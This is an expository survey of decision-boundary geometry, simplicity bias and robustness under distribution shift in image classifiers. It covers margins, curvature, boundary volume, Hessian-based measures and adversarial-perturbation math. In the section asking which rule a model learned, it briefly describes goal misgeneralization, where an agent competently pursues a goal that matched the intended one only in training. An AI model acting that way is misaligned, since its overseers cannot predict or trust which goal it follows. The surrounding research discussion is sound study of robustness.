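# Do geometrically simple decision boundaries predict robustness under distribution shift?

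## Decision boundaries, simplicity and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and trucks. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters). A training procedure tunes these parameters until the network's answers match the labels on a set of examples. A well-trained network usually does nearly as well on new examples from the same source (in-distribution data) as it did in training, but it often does much worse on examples from a different source (out-of-distribution data). A change too small for a person to notice can also make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

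One appealing explanation for robustness is that a network with a simple decision boundary is less likely to fail on new data than one whose boundary twists between the training examples. Whether this is true depends heavily on what "simple" means and on how the new data differ from the training data, and researchers have defined both simplicity and distribution shift in several ways.

### Boundary, margin and curvature

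For each input $x$ a network computes one score per class and answers with the class that scores highest. Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of the correct class and $f_j(x)$ for the score of its strongest rival. The difference

$$F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$$

is positive where the network answers correctly and negative where the rival wins. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $F(x) = 0$, a tie. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, use this definition to study boundaries directly in the space of pixels. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels that space has 3,072 dimensions, and the boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer.

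If inputs had only two dimensions, each could be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and the decision boundary would be a line dividing one class from the other. A point's margin is its distance to the nearest point on that line, which is the radius of a circle grown around it until the circle touches the line. The margin is therefore the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the network score the two classes equally.

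Curvature is how fast the boundary bends near a point, and it is zero for a flat boundary. It matters because the margin describes only the worst direction. If the boundary is a straight line one centimetre from an input, a push of 1.2 centimetres crosses it only when the push is within about 34 degrees of the shortest route, which is fewer than one direction in five. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius one centimetre centred on the input, the margin is still one centimetre, but a push of 1.2 centimetres crosses the boundary in every direction.

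A model is smooth if its output, or the slope of that output, changes slowly as the input changes. Smoothness is a property of the model's scores and is distinct from the flatness of its decision boundary, though people often confuse the two. Multiplying every score by ten makes the score function $F$ ten times as steep but leaves the boundary, where $F = 0$, unchanged.

### What "simple" can mean

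Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that the literature on neural networks uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity". Five of them matter here.

The most geometric definition of simplicity counts linear pieces. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. For example, a classifier that tells white swans from bears by colour needs little more than one linear piece and gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while one that uses shape needs a more intricate boundary but could be almost perfect. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) uses a related count, the number of regions within which the whole network behaves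 as a linear function.

Low curvature is a second sense of simplicity, and it is less similar to the first than it sounds. A boundary made of a thousand flat facets has no curvature except at the creases. A gentle arc has slight curvature everywhere, and no finite number of flat pieces can reproduce it exactly.

The third property is low sensitivity, which means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. The usual measure is the size of the input-output Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input.

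The fourth sense is low frequency. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, much as a chord is a sum of notes, and a function is simple in this sense if the slow waves dominate. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, turns this into a single number, the average frequency $k$ weighted by the strength $\tilde f(k)$ of each wave:

$$c(f) = \frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\, k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

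Finally, a function may be simple because it has a short description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model $p$, at a cost of $L(p)$ bits, and then whatever the model fails to predict:

$$L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)} -\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

A simple model is one with a small first term. Ideally, $L$ would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so researchers use proxies such as how much a compression algorithm shrinks the function's outputs. Kolmogorov complexity also need not match how easily a particular model can represent a function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) constructs a statistical model in which the two diverge, using one function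 with a very short description and another that is effectively a random lookup table.

Two of these senses can disagree sharply. Suppose a classifier takes a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 and answers "A" when its score is positive and "B" when it is negative. The score $100x$ gives one boundary point, at zero, while the score $0.01\sin(100x)$ gives 63. Yet the slope of the first is 100 everywhere and the slope of the second never exceeds 1, so by a measure of sensitivity the second classifier is a hundred times simpler. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) uses a Taylor expansion to make the general point that the change in output mixes the sizes of all the derivatives, so it cannot separate a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs.

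A simple boundary can also lie close to the data. In a two-feature dataset that Shah and colleagues sketch, a straight line based on only the first feature separates the classes perfectly, but a bent boundary that uses both features does so with a larger margin.

Researchers have tried to find a common measure of simplicity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, fit a polynomial to a network's output along the straight line between two data points and record how much weight falls on the high-degree terms. This measure is useful, but it adds a sixth definition of simplicity and does not replace the other five.

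### Simplicity bias and ways of changing it

A large network can fit the same training data in many ways. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions among those that fit. Part of this bias seems to exist before training starts. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that most settings of a network's parameters produce functions with short descriptions, so even randomly chosen parameters tend to produce a simple function.

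This early bias may not fully survive the rest of training. Das and colleagues trained a small image network with plain stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. They used small steps and varied the size of the random starting parameters. Every run fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels, but accuracy on test images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the size of the starting parameters. The difference disappeared with a standard, well-tuned training recipe. Claims about the bias of neural networks therefore need to specify how the networks were trained.

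Much of that recipe's effect comes from regularization, meaning any addition to training that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. The most common kind, weight decay, penalizes large parameters. Adversarial training instead alters the training inputs at each step to make the current network fail, then trains the network on the altered inputs. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training both moves the boundary away from the images and flattens it, which makes it hard to test either property alone this way.

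### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Experiments on simplicity include at least five kinds.

- An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody picks in order to make the model answer wrongly. In the attacks that Chang and colleagues run most often, no pixel value may move by more than 0.03.
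- Corruption means noise, blur, fog, heavy compression and the like. It can be severe, but nobody aims it at the model. The usual benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, applies such damage to the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
- A new source supplies fresh examples of the same classes. ImageNet-V2, a second test set for the large ImageNet photograph collection, is the best-known case. The difference is almost impossible to see, and networks still do worse on it.
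- A reversed correlation turns a helpful clue into a harmful one. In Colored MNIST the handwritten digits are red or green, and colour goes with the label in training but goes with the opposite label in the test. Colour is then a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in training but not after the shift.
- Transfer to new classes changes the task itself. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, train networks on CIFAR-10, freeze everything but the last layer, and fit a new last layer to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The original decision boundary is no longer in use. What carries over is the internal representation.

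Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, reduce much of this variety to two quantities. Let $p$ describe the training data and $q$ the test data, and consider features $z$ that do not determine the label. Some of these turn up in only one of the two datasets (call this set $S$), and some turn up in both but with a different relation to the label $y$ (call this set $T$). Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

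$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

measure diversity shift and correlation shift, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose red and green digits are equally common, and red goes with the label "1" nine times in ten during training but once in ten afterwards, with green the other way round. Diversity shift is then zero, because no new colour has appeared, and correlation shift is 0.8. Most of the benchmarks that Ye and colleagues examined show almost purely one or the other. Most of the special training methods they tried beat ordinary training on one group of benchmarks at best.

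Robustness to one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found only a low correlation between robustness to adversarial perturbations and accuracy on images from new sources. According to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), adversarial perturbations in training can worsen or improve robustness when a spurious correlation no longer holds, depending on how separable the features are and how strong that correlation was.

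### Predicting and causing

Simple boundaries could predict robustness without causing it. Measuring the boundaries of many models could then let us guess which ones will hold up under distribution shift, even if simplifying a particular model's boundary would not make it more robust. A prediction can be useful without a causal explanation, and Chou and colleagues defend their measurements on this ground. Doctors, for example, used cholesterol to judge the risk of heart disease well before anyone had mapped the pathways involved.

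Supporting a forecast requires a large and varied set of models. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 networks and compared about 40 complexity measures with the gap between training and test accuracy. They explain that such a comparison can mislead because a training setting, such as batch size, may both lower the measure and separately improve the network, making the two correlate even though neither affects the other. To partly correct for this, they compare only models that differ in a single setting, then average over the settings. A made-up measure that records a network's depth and is otherwise random scores 0.362 on ordinary rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.11 on the stricter version.

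This helps, but it does not establish causation. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) notes that a further test by Jiang and colleagues, which holds two settings fixed at a time, can leave other common causes uncontrolled. Predictions can also become less reliable when conditions change. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that a slightly different learning rate can reverse the trend of a widely used measure while the network performs about as well as before. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, found that measures that rank models well on clean images do not necessarily do so on corrupted ones.

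Testing a causal claim calls for an intervention. Chang and colleagues intervene on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by replacing its activation function (the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input) with one whose smoothness they can adjust. Zhang and colleagues first test their polynomial measure as a predictor across models, then intervene by using it as a penalty during training. It is hard to change one property of a network without changing others. Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, because, as Jiang and colleagues note, a penalty may have no effect if ordinary training was already enforcing the same preference.

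*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of model that predict numbers instead of classes. One was a readable model that sums curves over single features and pairs of features, and the other was LightGBM, a popular method built from decision trees. On 40 datasets with whole regions held out for testing, the readable model lost significantly less performance. The team credits its smoothness, but comparing two model families is not an intervention on smoothness, because the models differ in many other ways. The team had also set the weight of the explicit smoothness penalty to zero, so any smoothness came from the model's building blocks alone. The result is a decent reason to prefer such a model under diversity shift, but it is weak evidence that smoothness caused the smaller drop in performance.

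### Which rule did the model learn?

Before the colours flip in Colored MNIST, a network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape can give nearly the same answers, so their training scores don't show which is which. Agents raise the same problem with goals. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Apart from whether simplicity makes models robust, a second question is therefore whether regularizing a model towards simple structure, or towards legible structure that a person can read and describe, makes it easier to predict which rule or goal it will follow. An example of legible structure is an attention head, a component that a language model uses to relate words to each other, that tracks how deeply brackets nest. Regularization could make a model more predictable without making it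 more robust. If a network's structure clearly shows that it classifies by colour, anyone who has read that structure can predict that the network will fail when the colours flip.

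## How the shape of a network's decision boundary is measured

A decision boundary in a 3,072-dimensional space can't be viewed directly. It is often projected onto two dimensions, but this distorts distances and can make points that are far apart overlap. The methods in this section examine the boundary in the original space, mostly around particular inputs. They measure different properties, so a network can look simple by one method and complicated by another.

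### Distance in many directions

Paiton and colleagues start from a correctly classified test image $x$ and search for the shortest change $\delta$ that makes the network answer wrongly. They minimize

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta)} + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The first term pushes the image towards a wrong answer and the second keeps the change short. A binary search sets the weight $\lambda$. The network must misclassify the altered image, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The length of the resulting $\delta$ estimates the margin. It is an upper bound, because the optimizer may miss a closer point.

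Any adversarial attack produces one such vector. Paiton and colleagues repeat the search, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they have 50 directions in which the boundary is close. They then take 100 random mixtures of the first few directions and find the boundary along each by binary search. The distance along the mixtures would be long if the boundary approached the image only in thin spikes, and short if a broad sheet of boundary lay nearby.

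They ran this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, both image networks with shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers. Each came in two versions, one with ordinary (natural) training and one with adversarial training.

Most of the mixtures reached the boundary within a short distance. This distance grew slowly and smoothly as more directions were added, with most of the growth coming from the first few. A change of length 0.25 is about what you get by shifting every colour value by one brightness level out of 256. The reported accuracy figures imply that a change of this length fools the ordinary ResNet-50 on 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and on 89 along the tenth. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the numbers are 12 and zero.

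This is good evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets, but it has two limits. Fifty directions are under 2% of the 3,072 available, and the search picked them because the boundary was close in those directions. The team also counted a boundary point only if the altered image still had valid pixel values. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the random mixtures met that condition, and in the other directions the boundary lies outside the range of possible images.

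### Curvature

A surface can bend differently in different directions. A saddle, for example, curves up from front to back and down from side to side. The principal curvatures at a point are the amounts of bending along a set of perpendicular directions, including those where the bending is most extreme. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the shape operator.

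As before, let $F$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of its rival. Let $\nabla F$ be the vector of its slopes with respect to the pixels and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. In a direction $v$ of length 1 that runs along the boundary, the curvature is

$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^\top H v}{\lVert \nabla F\rVert}$$

The numerator measures how fast the slope of $F$ changes along $v$. Dividing by the size of the slope makes the result depend only on the boundary, so rescaling the scores does not change it.

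Take a circle of radius 2 with the correct class inside, so that $F(x,y) = 4 - x^2 - y^2$. At the top of the circle, the point $(0, 2)$, the slopes are $(0, -4)$ and the denominator is 4. The matrix $H$ has $-2$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The direction along the boundary is $v = (1, 0)$, so

$$\kappa = -\frac{-2}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

which is one over the radius, as it should be. The positive sign means that the boundary curves around the correctly classified region. A negative sign would mean that it bends away.

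For the actual computation, Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary near the point as the graph of a function $g$ of all the coordinates but one, and use

$$s = -\frac{(I + \nabla g\,\nabla g^\top)^{-1} H_g}{\sqrt{1+\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}}$$

where $H_g$ holds the second derivatives of $g$. On the circle, $g(x) = \sqrt{4-x^2}$ has slope 0 and second derivative $-\tfrac12$ at the top, so this also gives $\tfrac12$.

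One paper argues that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were wrong, and tests two of them on spheres. One fails badly because it leaves out a normalization. The criticism of the other seems overstated. That formula projects the Hessian $H$ onto the boundary and divides by $\lVert\nabla F\rVert$, and its average error on a sphere of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions is exactly $1/(nr)$. A list with every true curvature correct, plus one extra zero for the direction pointing off the surface, would give the same error. On the circle of radius 2, the formula still gives the correct curvature of $\tfrac12$ along the curve. In thousands of dimensions one extra zero hardly matters, so older measurements that used this formula correctly need not be discarded.

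ReLU networks pose a more serious problem. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network is linear within each of many small regions and its boundary consists of flat pieces. Second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and the formula gives zero curvature however much the boundary bends overall. For example, a regular polygon with 1,000 sides drawn inside the circle of radius 2 stays within about 0.00001 of the circle, yet the formula gives zero on every side. One remedy is to compare slopes at two points a small distance apart, but the result then depends on that distance. On the polygon, it is roughly $\tfrac12$, the circle's curvature, if the distance spans several sides, and zero if both points lie on the same side.

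Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with smoother ELU units in place of ReLUs, and found that this had little effect on accuracy. Their curvature results therefore come from networks similar to, but not the same as, the usual ReLU networks. They measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 images.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary both near the adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary test images. Curvature was much larger in the directions found by the search than in random ones, and the difference between ordinary and adversarial training was also clearer there. Someone who measured curvature only in random directions could easily conclude that adversarial training changes little. The ordinary networks also tended to have negative average curvature near the test images, with the boundary bending away from the image, although every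 boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures.

The team concludes that training method affects the boundary far more than architecture or test accuracy does. The two ordinary networks had nearly the same distances to the boundary. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet, which also resists attacks better, had the more distant boundary, but this difference in distance was small compared with the difference between training methods. The comparison is narrow because it covers two ResNets, with one training run for each CIFAR-10 network, and the curvature part of the architecture comparison used only ten images and eight directions.

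### How much boundary there is

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, use the volume of a decision boundary as a measure of complexity. Volume means length for a boundary in the plane, area for one in three-dimensional space, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. Like a sheet of paper, a crumpled boundary has more of it than a flat one that spans the same gap.

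Measuring the area of a surface in thousands of dimensions is hopeless, but estimating how much space lies close to it is feasible. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 connects the two. For a smooth boundary, the volume of the region within distance $\varepsilon$ of it is

$$V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon\left(k_0 + \frac{\varepsilon^2 k_2}{3} + \frac{\varepsilon^4 k_4}{15} + \cdots\right)$$

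where $k_0$ is the volume of the boundary itself and the later terms depend on its curvature. For small $\varepsilon$ the later terms vanish, and $V$ is proportional to $k_0$. Around the circle of radius 2, the ring between radii $2-\varepsilon$ and $2+\varepsilon$ has area $8\pi\varepsilon$, which is $2\varepsilon$ times the circumference, $4\pi$.

To estimate $V$, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points from a chosen region. At each point they run a fast one-step attack that changes every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, then record the fraction of points where the network's answer changes. The error of this estimate depends on the number of points and not on the number of dimensions, which is the method's main advantage. The attack sometimes misses a nearby boundary, so the estimate is a lower bound.

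The choice of region is crucial. The team tried the whole space of possible images but left out those results because they were too noisy. They kept two regions, one made up of small cubes around the training images and the other of small cubes around points between classes. To find each point between classes, they took two training images with different labels and repeatedly halved the line between them until they reached the boundary.

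They then trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Dropout is a form of regularization that switches off random units during training. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, the volume near the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the volume between the classes generally rose with dropout. The networks that generalized best therefore had less boundary near the data and often more of it between the classes.

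The results for convolutional networks support a weaker claim than the inverse relation between boundary volume and accuracy that Burfitt and colleagues describe, because the relation depends on which volume is used. Fully connected networks were less consistent still. On MNIST, the volume between classes fell with more dropout under one optimizer and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, the most accurate networks had the largest volume between classes. The team notes that the best accuracy tends to coincide with a turning point in one of the two volumes, but with two noisy curves, one could easily have a turning point near there by chance. All of these results concern accuracy on in-distribution test images, so they don't test robustness under distribution shift.

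Volume can also miss fine wrinkles. The curve $y = 0.001\sin(100x)$ is only about 0.25% longer than a straight line, yet its curvature reaches 10, that of a circle of radius 0.1. But volume works better than curvature for ReLU networks. The 1,000-sided polygon, for example, has almost exactly the same perimeter as its circle. Weyl's formula assumes a smooth surface. Burfitt and colleagues used ReLU networks throughout, and they argue that a faceted boundary approximates a smooth one.

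### Counting pieces through the training loss

Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, study the boundary without searching for it in pixel space. They use the Hessian of the training loss. Like $H$ above, this is a matrix of second derivatives, but they are taken with respect to the network's parameters instead of the pixels. Each eigenvector is a direction in which the parameters can be changed, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In a trained network, most eigenvalues are close to zero and a handful are large.

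They found that the few sharp directions correspond to sections of the decision boundary. Changing the parameters to move a section of the boundary helps the examples just on one side and hurts those just on the other, and no other small change increases the loss as much. To check this, the team took an input, computed the parameter change that would most affect the network's confidence in its own answer there, and compared the direction of that change with each eigenvector. Near the boundary, the directions matched almost perfectly, and the sign of the match flipped when the input crossed to the other side. A toy problem with five points on a line and two boundary points had two large eigenvalues, one for each boundary point.

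Sabanayagam and colleagues compute the share of eigenvectors that, on average, line up noticeably with at least some of the training data, and treat a small share as a sign of a simple boundary. To get complicated boundaries for comparison, they started some networks from parameters that had already fitted random labels. On a subset of MNIST with three digit classes, the share was 0.037 for networks with a normal start and 0.109 for those started from the random-label parameters. The normally started networks also generalized better.

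Flatness, a more familiar measure, ranked the networks in the wrong order. A trained network is at a flat minimum if its loss rises little when its parameters change slightly, and many researchers expect such networks to generalize well. A common measure of flatness is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues (lower is flatter). This sum was 6.3 for the normal networks and 0.9 for the badly initialized ones, so by this measure the networks with more complicated boundaries were at flatter minima.

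Simplicity bias can also make the new measure misleading. The team built a dataset of clusters, much like the two-feature data of Shah and colleagues, in which a straight line can separate the classes. Ordinary training produced a boundary close to that line and very near the data. Training that began from a network already fitted to another dataset produced a more bent boundary with a wider margin, and this one generalized better. The eigenvector count was almost the same for both. A method that rewards simple boundaries cannot penalize one that is *too* simple, and anyone worried about shortcut features most needs to catch that case.

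Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the margin. They pick the training examples that line up most strongly with the top eigenvector, adjust an artificial input until it lines up as well as possible (which puts it on the boundary), and measure the distance between the examples and that input. In the cluster example, this correctly identifies the wider margin. Because the combined method relies on training examples, it can still overlook a complicated stretch of boundary far from all of them, where shifted data may land. The team computed the Hessian exactly, so they used small datasets and networks of around 100,000 parameters. It is not known whether the count stays informative in large modern networks.

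### Margins along chosen directions

A single margin gives the distance to the boundary but not which features of the image the network relies on. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, get at this by restricting the search. They choose a set of directions $S$ and look for the shortest change within $S$ that alters the answer:

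$$\min_{\delta \in S} \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{such that the answer at } x+\delta \text{ differs from the answer at } x$$

The network's decision depends on those directions if this restricted margin is small, and hardly depends on them if it is very large.

The first test used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction carried the label and the other 99 were noise. A fully connected network classified the test set perfectly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 when the search could use any of the other 99. The margin was 102 in a random set of three directions perpendicular to the useful one, but 28 in three random directions chosen without that restriction, because a random direction nearly always overlaps a little with the useful one. The method's main weakness is that it requires a good guess about where the features are before measuring.

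For images, they measured margins at different spatial frequencies, from low (broad patches of light and dark) to high (fine texture). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were much more even across frequencies, which suggests that those networks also use fine texture that people barely see. To find out whether the pattern came from the data or from the networks, the team swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained again. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins largely swapped too, though not exactly, so most of the pattern came from the data.

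*Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper from the same group, connects this to changes in the data. The group removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, which left the images looking almost the same. Networks trained on the original images did badly on the filtered ones. Networks trained on the filtered images lost a little accuracy but did equally well on both sets, and their margins at high frequencies became very large. The boundary measurement explains this failure under distribution shift by where the boundary lies relative to a feature that later disappears, not by how simple the boundary is.

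### Directions an architecture makes hard to use

The result of the swapped-frequency experiment depended mostly on the data, but Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, found a case where the result depends on the architecture. They placed two classes on two concentric circles in a plane, put the plane in a high-dimensional space, and filled the other dimensions with noise. A plain fully connected network learned the circular boundary at every orientation of the plane. A ResNet18, which is far larger, seldom learned it when the orientation was random. It fitted the training examples using noise in other directions, then failed on new ones.

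Their explanation is the Geometric Invariance Hypothesis. Before training, an architecture already responds more strongly to changes in some input directions than in others. They summarize this by averaging over many random settings of the parameters $\theta$:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\nabla_x f\,\nabla_x f^\top\right]$$

where $\nabla_x f$ is the vector of slopes of the network's output with respect to its input. The hypothesis is that training can reshape the network's response only in directions where $G$ is large. For fully connected networks $G$ is about the same in every direction, so nothing is off limits.

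A tiny example of theirs shows how a direction can drop out. Take three inputs, one filter with two weights that slides along them, and an average of the two results:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big[\theta_1 x_1 + (\theta_1+\theta_2)\,x_2 + \theta_2 x_3\big]$$

If the first and third inputs each increase by 1 and the second decreases by 1, the output changes by $\tfrac12[\theta_1 - (\theta_1+\theta_2) + \theta_2]$, which is zero for every choice of weights. Training therefore cannot make this model respond to that pattern. In real networks the restriction is weaker, but the response in such directions still changes very slowly.

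To test this on real images, Movahedi and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures by a rule that depended on a single direction, and varied that direction from strongly to weakly favoured. Three kinds of network always reached perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy fell as the direction became less favoured, and it fell sooner for curved rules than for a straight cut. In a test on artificial data, the networks could use either a straight boundary along a weakly favoured direction or a curved one in strongly favoured directions. As the straight boundary's direction became less favoured, the networks increasingly used the curved one. A network's architecture therefore partly determines which boundaries are "simple" for it.

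The result from Movahedi and colleagues is compatible with the conclusion of Paiton and colleagues that architecture matters little, because the two groups tested different things. Paiton and colleagues compared two ResNets on ordinary photographs and measured how far away the boundary was and how much it bent. Two ResNets probably favour similar directions, and photographs presumably carry most of their useful information in directions that ResNets handle well. Movahedi and colleagues compared different families of networks and deliberately put the useful information in directions that some networks handle poorly. The ImageNet pictures with swapped frequencies may be a milder case of the same thing. Swapping frequencies destroys no information, but the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.2% to 68.1%. A training recipe tuned for normal photographs could explain part of that drop.

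The hypothesis has its own gaps. $G$ describes slopes averaged over many networks, so it can suggest where boundaries are likely to form but does not measure the curvature of any particular boundary. The proofs cover simple networks with one or two hidden layers, and the experiments used small images, mostly with the usual normalization layers removed. Estimating $G$ accurately also required replacing ReLU with a smoother unit. Running the procedure of Paiton and colleagues on a fully connected network and a ResNet trained on the same images would test the disagreement directly.

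## Why low curvature helps against small adversarial changes

Adversarial training changes the margin and the curvature together, but a calculation shows how curvature could matter by itself. The calculation approximates the loss near an image as a quadratic function and estimates how much an attacker has to change the image to fool the classifier.

### The smallest harmful step

Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss at an image $x$, with the network's parameters held fixed. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, the answer flips when the probability of the correct class drops to one half, where the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Call the gap between this threshold and the image's current loss $c$. Now move a distance $r$ in one direction, along which the loss has slope $g$ and curvature (second derivative) $v$:

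$$\ell(r) \approx \ell(0) + g r + \tfrac12 v r^2$$

The answer flips once the loss has risen by $c$. Setting $gr + \tfrac12 vr^2 = c$ and taking the positive solution gives the smallest harmful step:

$$r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2vc}}{v}$$

With $g = c = 1$, in arbitrary units, the loss becomes a straight line and the step $r$ approaches 1 as $v$ approaches 0. At $v = 4$ the step is $(-1+\sqrt{9})/4 = 0.5$, and at $v = 12$ it is $(-1+\sqrt{25})/12$, or about 0.33. The same increase in curvature therefore shortens the step more when $v$ is small. Negative curvature helps the defender by lengthening the step. At $v = -0.5$ the step is 2, and below that the loss never reaches the threshold.

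A gentle slope does not guarantee a large margin if the curvature is high. With $g = 0.1$, the harmful step is 10 at zero curvature but only 0.68 at $v = 4$. Someone who measured only the slope at the image would badly overestimate the margin in the second case.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, extend this to images with thousands of pixels. Let $\nabla\ell$ be the vector of slopes, $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction, and $u$ that direction. Under the quadratic approximation, the smallest harmful change $r^*$ satisfies

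$$\frac{\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2}}-1\right) \le \lVert r^*\rVert \le \frac{|\nabla\ell^\top u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(\nabla\ell^\top u)^2}}-1\right)$$

The lower bound applies the one-dimensional formula to the whole slope, while the upper bound applies it only to the part of the slope along $u$, the most curved direction. The two bounds are therefore equal exactly when the steepest direction is also the most curved. On CIFAR-10, the alignment between these directions, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial images. Two random directions would have an alignment of about 0.02. With a total slope of 1, $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4$, the smallest harmful change is between 0.5 and 0.61 for an alignment of 0.43, and between 0.5 and 0.52 for an alignment of 0.90.

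The curvature in these formulas is that of the loss, and the boundary can be flat where the loss is curved. Suppose a classifier with one input $x$ has the score $wx$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-wx})$. The boundary is $x = 0$ for any nonzero $w$, but the curvature of the loss there is $w^2/4$, which is 0.25 for $w = 1$ and 25 for $w = 10$. A training penalty on the curvature of the loss can therefore fall because the scores shrink, with no change in the boundary, so an attack is needed to test whether the margin has grown.

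### Flat boundaries close to the data

A linear classifier has a flat boundary but can still have a tiny margin. For example, a classifier might add up the 3,072 pixel values of an image with weights of +1 or −1. If the total is 5, the margin is $5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.09. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving every value by about 0.0016 in the right direction, which is less than half of one brightness level out of 256. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape.

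If the margin is held fixed, flattening a boundary does nothing against the worst-case attack, but it does help against random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that in a space with $d$ dimensions, noise must travel about $\sqrt d$ times the margin to cross a flat boundary, because only about $1/\sqrt d$ of a step in a random direction lies along the shortest route to it. With 3,072 input dimensions, the factor is about 55.

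In the example above, random noise typically has to reach a length of about 5 to cross the boundary, which means changing each pixel value by about 23 brightness levels, while the attacker needed less than half a level. The factor of 55 is typical but not guaranteed, since about a third of random lines meet the boundary sooner.

Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can pick the worst change within $m$ randomly chosen directions. The factor is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$. If the attacker controls 1% of the directions, the factor falls to about 10, so noise that is mostly random and only slightly adversarial can still be dangerous.

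These results carry over to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For purely random noise and 3,072 inputs, the theorem requires the boundary's tightest bend to have a radius of at least 15,000 times the margin, and its full condition is even stricter. The results may still hold when this condition isn't met, and Fawzi and colleagues found that the predicted distances closely matched those of real image networks. A network with a flat boundary close to the data can therefore pass every test with random noise despite having almost no margin.

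### Penalties on curvature, slope and non-linearity

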